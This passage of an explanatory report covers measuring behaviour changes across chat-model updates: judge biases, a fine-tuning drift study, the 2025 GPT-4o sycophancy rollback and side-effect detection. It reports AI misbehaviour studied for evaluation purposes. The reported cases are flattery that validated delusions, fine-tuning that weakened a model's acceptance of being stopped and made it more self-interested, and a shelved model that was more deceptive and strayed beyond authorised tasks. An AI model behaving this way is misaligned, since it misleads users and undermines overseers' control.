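When a model answers each prompt only once, the results depend heavily on chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

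Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics that much of the later work builds on. Part of the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of prompts, and the rest comes from the model's randomness when it answers each one. If each version answers every prompt K times, the standard error of a paired difference is

√((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K)/n),

where ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure the randomness of each version's answers. More answers reduce only the σ terms, while more prompts reduce everything. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to get steadier results. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between prompts.

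If randomness accounts for three quarters of the variance in the example, generating five answers per prompt instead of one would cut the standard error from 1.0 to 0.63 points. To detect a true 2-point rise with 80 per cent power, the lab would then need about 800 prompts instead of 2,000, but 4,000 answers per version instead of 2,000. Generating more answers per prompt therefore makes sense when good prompts are harder to get than answers.

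Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when each pair was compared question by question, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. In the example closest to an unversioned update, Wang used 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same saved model. Analysing their results as separate samples could not distinguish them. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing, and 3.5 when Wang also averaged the results over five successive stages of training. All of these tests had right answers, so the relative size of the two sources of noise may be different for a behaviour like flattery.

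Some published error bars are too narrow because they come only from repeated runs of the same prompts. They reflect how much the model's answers vary between runs, but not how much the result might change with another equally good set of prompts.

### Related prompts and understated error

Test writers often stretch a small set of ideas by rewording or translating them. If ten of the lab's prompts describe the same bakery, their results are correlated, like repeated votes by one user. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. With dᵢ for the difference on prompt i and d̄ for the average difference, the standard error becomes

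(1/n) × √(Σ (sum of dᵢ − d̄ within the cluster)²),

where the outer sum runs over the clusters. Differences that point the same way within a cluster add up before the squaring, so they widen the interval.

Miller measured the effect of clustering in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated every question as independent, but 1.34 points after allowing for questions that shared a passage. The full test therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would.

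The judge is another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three LLM judges assessed the safety of 141 answers from four chat models. The choice of judge accounted for 44 per cent of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers for another 17 per cent. Across this study and one on political content, conventional standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than those that allowed for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions.

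When a single judge compares the responses, adding prompts only narrows the interval around that judge's opinion. On 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 95 per cent intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions contained the average verdict of the full panel of judges only 78 per cent of the time. Averaging over several judges helped more than any other single change.

### Biases of LLM judges

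LLM judges also make systematic errors. Like human voters, a judge may favour an answer because of its position, which a lab can correct for by showing each pair in both orders. A judge may also prefer text it wrote, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. A lab that uses its old version as the judge could therefore get results that favour the old version.

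*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists further biases, including preferences for longer answers, majority opinions and a particular emotional tone. It also cites earlier research which found that fake references and rich formatting sway both LLM and human judges. A judge asked for a general quality score might therefore rate an update higher because of the invented references that the lab hoped to catch.

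The bias towards length is strong but not universal. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the judges it tested preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Combining several judges can average out their individual biases, but not a bias they all share.

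### When a judge's bias cancels

These biases matter less if the lab only wants to know how two versions differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's blind spots and biases cancel if they are the same for both versions. If a judge is half a point too strict with both, the difference between their scores will still be correct. The judge therefore doesn't have to be more capable than the model it grades, as long as it understands the behaviour well enough to rate it.

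*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), an earlier study of methods for making models cheaper to run, supports this argument. A second judge regraded a tenth of the answers on a seven-point scale. Its scores averaged 0.36 points lower than the first judge's, but it ranked the modified models in the same order.

For yes-or-no labels, a formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, shows how far the cancellation goes. If θ is the true rate of a behaviour, q₁ the share of real cases that the judge catches and q₀ the share of other answers that it correctly clears, the judge will on average report a rate of

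(q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of the endorsements and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other answers. If the true rates are 10 and 12 per cent, it will report 13.5 and 15.2 per cent. Both figures are too high, but subtracting one from the other cancels the constant 1 − q₀, which is 0.05 here. The measured rise is 1.7 points instead of 2.0 because the judge's errors multiply the true difference by 0.85 (0.90 − 0.05).

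The argument fails if the update changes the judge's error rate. Suppose the true rate stays at 10 per cent but the new answers are longer, and the judge wrongly flags 7 per cent of the innocent ones instead of 5. The measured rate for the new version will be 15.3 per cent, a rise of 1.8 points, which is almost the same as the result for the real rise. Conversely, if only subtle flattery increased and the judge can't detect it, the measured difference will be zero.

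Kaplan supports the cancellation argument with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The expected difference is zero, however biased the judge is. This test can reveal noise and faults in the analysis, but both sets have the same typical length and style, so it can't show whether the judge would treat a new version differently for writing longer answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large errors when LLM judges compared two unrelated models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics the models were almost equally accurate, but two judges put Gemma behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points. In biology Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points, but the judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Two versions of the same model are probably more alike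 than these two models, so the errors should usually be smaller, but a lab has to check this.

An evaluation can correct for the judge's errors by having people label a sample of answers from each version and measuring the judge's error rates separately for each. In Fiedler's biology test, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with one of the judges. A method that used human labels from each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Labels are also expensive. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-labelled answers gave an interval 10 points wide for a single rate, which is too wide to detect a 2-point change.

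If the lab knows which feature biases the judge's scores, it can adjust for it. HealthBench grades medical answers against lists of points they should contain, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate the effect of length. It now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 3.0 points more than its predecessor before the adjustment and 1.8 more after it, so about 40 per cent of the apparent improvement came from length.

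### Testing the method on known changes

Kaplan's drift study, published in October 2026, is unusual because it measures the smallest change in behaviour such a test can detect. It uses two open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no separate reasoning phase.

The test has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. The second has 30 questions that test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six paraphrases. The third set has 35 single harmful requests that the model should refuse. A larger language model labels every reply as desirable or not. Kaplan treats the paraphrases of a question as a cluster, which matters because their correlation tripled the variance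 of some comparisons.

To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then compared each result with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers. This separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself, which can be large. Fine-tuning Llama on correct medical advice alone reduced its refusals of harmful requests by 19 points, although Kaplan hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

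In the null test, each of 40 model set-ups answered every question twice. On self-interest, a set-up's two runs typically differed by about 3 points, though the differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6 points. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. A 3-point gap between an old and a new version on this battery could therefore easily be noise.

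Most of that noise came from the models. When the grader labelled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than making the grader more consistent. This is compatible with Messing's finding about the importance of the judge, because Messing measured how much different judges disagree, while Kaplan measured how consistently one judge repeats itself.

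The smallest change that the test could detect 80 per cent of the time depended on the model's starting point. Qwen with reasoning gave the desired self-interest answer about 95 per cent of the time, so its results varied little and the test could detect a shift of about 3 points. For Llama, and for Qwen without reasoning, the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points on the batteries with paraphrases. Detecting a 5-point shift in those models would take 50 to 140 questions per battery. On the harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points.

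### What "no change" can mean

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.5 Instant as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor on the six kinds of disallowed content that showed no significant decline. For one of them, hate, the share of acceptable answers fell from 90.4 to 82.7 per cent, which is a larger fall than the significant one for sexual content. The fall for hate may be due to chance, but the test doesn't show that the two versions are equally safe.

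An equivalence bound gives a more useful answer. The tester calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval and reports the smallest range centred on zero that contains it. The level is 90 per cent because the tester runs two tests, one for each end of the range, each at the usual 5 per cent error rate. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the lab can say that any change is probably within 3.6 points either way, but not that it is within 3.

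Kaplan found no significant shift in self-interest in Qwen without reasoning when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, but the bound on the shift was 9.2 points. With reasoning on and three quarters of the answers harmful, the bound was only 2.9 points. Kaplan compared these bounds with a threshold of 5 points that had not been fixed before the measurements. It is better to choose the threshold first, as Kaplan did in the September study, using 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. By that standard, a model compressed to 4 bits per weight was equivalent to the original, but the 3-bit versions were not.

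### Shifts that a test can miss

An overall score, like an overall win rate, can hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan scored Qwen on seven dimensions, including honesty and resistance to pressure from users, before and after harmful fine-tuning. The overall share of desirable answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But the score for self-interest worsened by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

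To avoid the bias from picking out the largest results, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two dimensions and retested them. In the retest, self-interest scores fell by 12 points, which was clearly significant. Oversight scores fell by less, and that result was uncertain.

Reasoning hid even larger changes. The table shows how many percentage points the share of desirable self-interest answers changed, compared with the version Kaplan fine-tuned on correct advice.

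| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90 per cent of its training answers were harmful, but the same weights showed a shift of 30 points at 75 per cent when reasoning was off. Measurements of the model's internal activity also changed steadily with the share of harmful answers, which suggests that the training had changed the model even at shares where it seemed unaffected.

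Brief reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at the 75 per cent level, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan checked whether the model was reaching a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then giving a respectable answer, but this happened in fewer than 2 per cent of replies.

The cause is uncertain. The fine-tuning data contained no written reasoning, so the training may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training another chance to take effect. Part of the explanation is that reasoning raised all the versions' scores close to perfect, which left little room for differences. A lab that adjusts thinking time, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 in January 2026, can't assume that results from one setting hold at another.

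It is unclear how well these figures apply to updates of commercial chat models. Both of Kaplan's models are small, with 8 to 9 billion weights, and the changes were deliberate and often extreme. Kaplan tested no closed models or provider updates, and the main experiments covered only three kinds of behaviour. The questions also looked like test questions, which matters if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Hardware differences between rented servers also shifted the unmodified Qwen's scores by up to about 3 points. The reasoning-on results in the table come from different servers, so the bound of 2.9 points understates the uncertainty.

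## How a launch is decided and watched: the April 2025 GPT-4o rollback

Before a lab replaces one version of a model with another, it usually has several measurements, which sometimes conflict. Users may prefer the new version and offline evaluations may look fine while a few experienced testers still dislike it, so the lab has to decide which evidence counts most. OpenAI faced this choice with the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. It launched the update because the user tests and offline evaluations looked good, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered its users.

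### The review before launch

OpenAI described its review process on 2 May 2025, a week after the update. Each candidate model went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Estimated how useful the model would be |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Advice |
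| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Showed whether users liked the model |

Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and most of them concerned deliberate misuse of the model. OpenAI was also developing tests for invented facts and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a release. Mainly for its most advanced models, OpenAI ran two further safety checks: testing whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A modest update to an existing chat model would probably not have needed either check.

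OpenAI's staff call the spot checks "vibe checks". The testers are model designers who know the company's Model Spec well and spend a lot of time talking to each candidate model. They look for problems that the automated tests and the A/B test might miss, relying partly on taste. OpenAI did not describe a rule for what to do when the testers' impressions conflicted with the test results.

### Separate changes combined into one model

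An update of this kind usually contains many small adjustments. OpenAI's teams test them separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate the result. The April candidate included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The change to feedback affected reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers. OpenAI's signals included correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

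Changes that look harmless separately can combine badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 point below an honest one, and that two changes add 0.6 and 0.5 points in favour of flattery. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points and training begins to make flattery more common. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

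OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The direct way to check it would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure sycophancy in each version. OpenAI published no such results. It said that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What the testers and the A/B test found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, gave a fuller account of the internal tests. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI's engineers created many versions of GPT-4o, selected a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. A version known internally as HH did best. According to four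 employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check. One member told the newspaper that HH "felt off". It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. That would have left managers with little more than a vague unease to weigh against good test results. If the employees are right that at least one team had named the problem, the company could have written prompts to test for it before launch.

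Both accounts could be true if "explicitly flagged" refers to a formal finding and the Slack channel was informal. The employees were recalling events from seven months earlier, while OpenAI wrote within days but was explaining its own mistake. The detail about the Slack channel is specific and comes from three people, so part of the team had probably identified sycophancy by name. The article places the channel before the launch decision but doesn't give a date.

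The two accounts agree about the decision. OpenAI considered whether the testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good evaluation and A/B test results, and chose to launch it.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. In its release note, OpenAI mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

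Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other users complained that it called them geniuses. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The release note described what the developers had intended, and users could not have predicted these behaviours from its phrase "more proactive".

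OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced", but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't restore an older version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

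The rollback also did not restore exactly what users had before. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the next major model, mentions that the company adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use. ChatGPT's answers from mid-April and from May could therefore have differed even though the model's weights were the same.

### Why the measurements missed it

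The offline evaluations covered personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made this work part of the launch review. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was under way, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety evaluations were also a poor fit because they mostly assumed a malicious user, while a person can receive flattery after simply asking for an honest opinion of a business plan.

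The A/B test had a different weakness, because it measured thumbs ratings and the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings too. Good ratings in the test therefore showed that the training had worked, but they were weak evidence that users were better off. The test also measured side-by-side choices and usage, but these didn't correct the problem, since a flattered user may well choose the flattering answer and return the next day.

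OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only with flattery that users eventually tire of.

The A/B test may have measured preferences correctly despite the public outcry. The people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, and the average user might still have liked HH. OpenAI hasn't published a win rate from before or after the launch that would settle this. It withdrew the update because of how the model behaved, not because of a fall in popularity.

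Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a gradual change. Suppose a model flatters users in 10 per cent of its answers and each of five updates adds one percentage point. If the standard error of each comparison is also one point, a test will detect any single increase only about one time in six. After five updates the rate is 15 per cent, and the same test would easily detect the difference between the newest version and the original. A lab can therefore keep an old snapshot and compare each new version with it. In April 2025 the previous version was GG, which was already too sycophantic by Altman's description, so a comparison with it would have understated how far GPT-4o had moved.

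### Should expert testers be able to stop a launch?

The testers were right about HH, and Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow automated evaluations and A/B tests instead of them. There is a good argument for giving such testers a veto. Tests measure only what their designers thought of, while a person talking to the model can notice something nobody anticipated. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a mistaken launch would reach a great many people, and a delay of a few weeks would have made little difference to most of them.

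But this is one case, chosen because it went wrong. To judge the testers' reliability, we would need to know how often they had disliked an update that turned out to be good, but OpenAI hasn't published this. The testers didn't all have the same concern, and some people dislike any change in a familiar product. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. A tester attached to GPT-4o's manner might have wanted to block GPT-5, even though the experts whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite agreed that it was safer.

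Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 100 candidate updates have a serious flaw, and that testers veto 80 per cent of the flawed ones and 20 per cent of the good ones. They will stop 8 flawed updates and 18 good ones, so most of their vetoes will be mistaken. The veto rule will still be worthwhile if launching a flawed update does more than 2.25 times (18 divided by 8) as much harm as blocking a good one. An update that might encourage somebody's delusions easily meets that condition, but one that makes the model use too many bullet points may not.

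A lab can avoid blocking most good updates that testers object to if it treats an objection as a reason to run another test rather than as a veto. Once Model Behavior had complained about excessive praise, OpenAI could have written prompts that invite flattery and compared HH's responses with those of earlier versions. If such a test catches 80 per cent of the flawed updates that testers object to and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the good ones, the lab will block about six flawed updates and one good one. Compared with a veto, it will release two more flawed updates and 17 more good ones. This works only when testers can say what bothers them. If they can report only that a model feels wrong, the lab still has to choose between delaying the update and risking the release of a flawed one.

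### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems, including hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality. It would do so even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was an indirect measurement or an expert's impression. It would also add sycophancy evaluations to the launch review, give more weight to spot checks and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

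The release notes soon became more detailed. On 12 May 2025 OpenAI announced even a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions, which made it more likely to use the image generator when asked for a picture. In June OpenAI warned of occasional drops in audio quality in ChatGPT's voice mode, and of unintended sounds that resembled advertisements or background music. But the notes for the text updates of February, March and May 2026 listed improvements but no limitations.

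For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4o and GPT-5's fast chat model for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages that could draw out flattery. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new model 0.052, a fall of 64 per cent. OpenAI also graded a random sample of answers from early A/B tests with real users. The new model's answers were sycophantic 69 per cent less often than the latest GPT-4o's for free users and 75 per cent less often for paying users.

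Agreement between the offline and live results is reassuring, because a fixed set of prompts might not resemble what people ask. But OpenAI gave neither the sample sizes nor the rate of sycophancy in live answers, so readers can't tell whether the rate fell from 10 per cent to 3 or from 1 per cent to 0.3. The company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If it graded the tests in a similar way, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler forms. Human graders who had not seen the training scores could check this.

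The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was a numbered release, so the decision doesn't show how strictly OpenAI reviews unversioned updates. When an unversioned update fails its review, users usually never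 learn it existed.

### Scores for updates under the same name

OpenAI's clearest published before-and-after comparison is for the GPT-5 Instant update of 3 October 2025, which it developed with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, gives the scores. On difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 per cent for the August version to 92.6 per cent for the update. On conversations about emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7 to 97.6 per cent.

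Neither test existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran both on that version afterwards. It had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older version at a disadvantage. If two equally good models have different weaknesses, a test made from the first model's failures will make the second look better. This selection likely exaggerates the improvements in the addendum, though they are probably too large for it to explain entirely.

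The update was announced as a change in how the model supports people in distress, but it may also have slightly increased wrong answers to factual questions. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 such questions, the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer rose from 49 to 52 per cent. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points. The rise is then about 2.7 standard errors by these rounded figures, so it is probably not due to chance.

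For most of the first half of 2026, OpenAI described its same-name updates only in words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the update of 6 August, also included scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. The table shows the percentage of acceptable answers on some of the report's deliberately difficult tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
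|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

OpenAI presented the May update as a change in style, but the model's handling of gore and sexual content also improved greatly. A company could just as easily leave a deterioration out of an update note, and users would have no way to know.

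The August report also has gaps. Its safety tables compare the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the Instant models, because it replaced GPT-5.5 Instant as the usual chat model, but not with the GPT-5.6 Sol that paying subscribers had been able to use since 9 July. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, also uses GPT-5.5 Instant as its baseline when it reports 68 per cent fewer answers with factual errors on financial, medical and legal prompts. These comparisons don't show subscribers how GPT-5.6 Sol had changed since July. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where most use takes place, and a model can behave differently when it reasons for longer. The report has no section on sycophancy, although OpenAI may still test for it internally.

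Readers also cannot safely combine scores from successive reports into one series. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant 82.7 per cent for its answers on hate in its May 2026 report, and 100 per cent in August. The company warns that its policies, graders and test sets change, and that results from different reports are generally not directly comparable. Comparisons within one report are more reliable, because OpenAI can run all the versions through the same test.

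Safety reports on updates that keep a model's name seem to be becoming more common. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists one for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna. ChatGPT's release notes for 29 October mention only larger usage allowances, so people who follow the notes would not have learned of the second update. That update may have applied only outside ordinary chats.

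### Live checks during and after launch

By 2026 OpenAI was also looking for harmful answers during its live experiments, which in April 2025 had mainly measured what users liked. The results can be hard to interpret, as they were for the August 2026 update. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable answers rose from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent, a statistically significant increase, but OpenAI saw no increase in the live experiment. It launched the model and said it would investigate the disparity.

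Both results may be correct, because the simulated users were deliberately adversarial and real ones mostly aren't. The live test may also have been too small. Suppose 100,000 people try each version, one in a thousand of them talks about self-harm, and the share of those people who get an unacceptable answer rises from 1 to 3 per cent. OpenAI would expect one bad case with the old version and three with the new, far too few to tell a real increase from chance. OpenAI has not said how many people took part or how many relevant conversations it examined. The August model still did better on this test than the version users had in May, which counts in favour of OpenAI's decision.

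After a full launch, a company has far more data. It can run automated classifiers over the answers and track the share they flag. If the usual share is 0.50 per cent, the standard error for a million answers is 0.007 percentage points, so a rise to 0.53 per cent would stand out within a day on a popular service. The company still has to rule out other causes, such as a news event that changes what people ask about. It can do this by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for comparison.

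This kind of monitoring led to the o4-mini rollback of June 2025. OpenAI didn't publish how much content flags increased or what kind of content was flagged. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, and if it made them longer, the extra text could have accounted for part of the increase. Withdrawing the snapshot was still reasonable, because the company could study the cause afterwards with little harm to users.

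Monitoring works only for problems the company looks for. In March 2025, a month before the HH launch, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. After GPT-5's release, the company examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. A similar measurement in spring 2025 might have shown whether GG or HH was making these problems worse.

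Monitoring must also cover the system that delivers the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software drop the most probable next token. The model's weights were not at fault, so testing them on a correctly working server would not have revealed these faults.

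The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the fault would at first have raised the overall failure rate by only 0.16 points, which few evaluations could detect. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

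Anthropic's evaluations missed the deterioration users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, which made the complaints harder to investigate. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

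## Finding differences that nobody thought to test for

Evaluations and monitoring usually measure behaviours chosen in advance, but an update can change others. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained models for narrow purposes, such as answering medical questions, and compared each with its predecessor on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. When they fine-tuned models on one field or one policy in the usual way, only 7 to 36 per cent of the changed answers were in the area they meant to change. One medical update changed 9.9 per cent of a model's answers outside medicine, but accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out.

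A lab can look for unexpected changes by comparing the answers of two versions of a model without first choosing a behaviour to test. It gives both versions the same varied prompts, asks a language model to describe how the answers differ, and tests each description on answers that weren't used to write it. The test is essential because two sets of answers always differ somehow, even if the same model wrote both. Usama and Qadir found that changing how a server grouped its requests altered the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of an unchanged model's chat answers.

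### Proposing a difference and testing it

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this idea in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their procedure first sorts a large set of prompts into groups on similar topics. If the prompts have no ready-made categories, software converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups prompts whose numbers are close together. A difference that appears only in questions about religion, for example, is easier to spot in a group of such questions than in a random mixture.

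Both versions then answer every prompt under the same settings. The procedure sets aside some prompts in each group, along with all their answers, for testing. It gives 20 of each version's remaining answers in the group to a strong language model, GPT-5 in these experiments. GPT-5 then describes one proposed difference between the versions for each group, in at most about 100 words.

A cheaper language model scores each held-out answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits the description of the old version. The model receives the description, the prompt and the answer, but not which version wrote the answer. If the description is useful, old answers should get higher scores than new ones.

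Pope and colleagues measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen old answer scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three old answers score 90, 70 and 40, and three new ones score 60, 30 and 20. The old answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The AUC would be about 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one.

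The Mann–Whitney test calculates how often chance alone would produce an AUC at least this high. If the scorer rates N answers, half from each version, and the description is useless, the standard error of the AUC is about 1/√(3N), or 0.053 for 120 answers. An AUC of 0.60 is then 1.9 standard errors above 0.5, and chance would produce a value at least that high about 3 per cent of the time.

An AUC doesn't directly show how many answers changed, but it can be converted into a difference in rates if the scorer detects only one yes-or-no habit, such as using a table. The AUC is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the two versions' rates, so an AUC of 0.60 means a difference of 20 percentage points.

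### Controlling the false discovery rate

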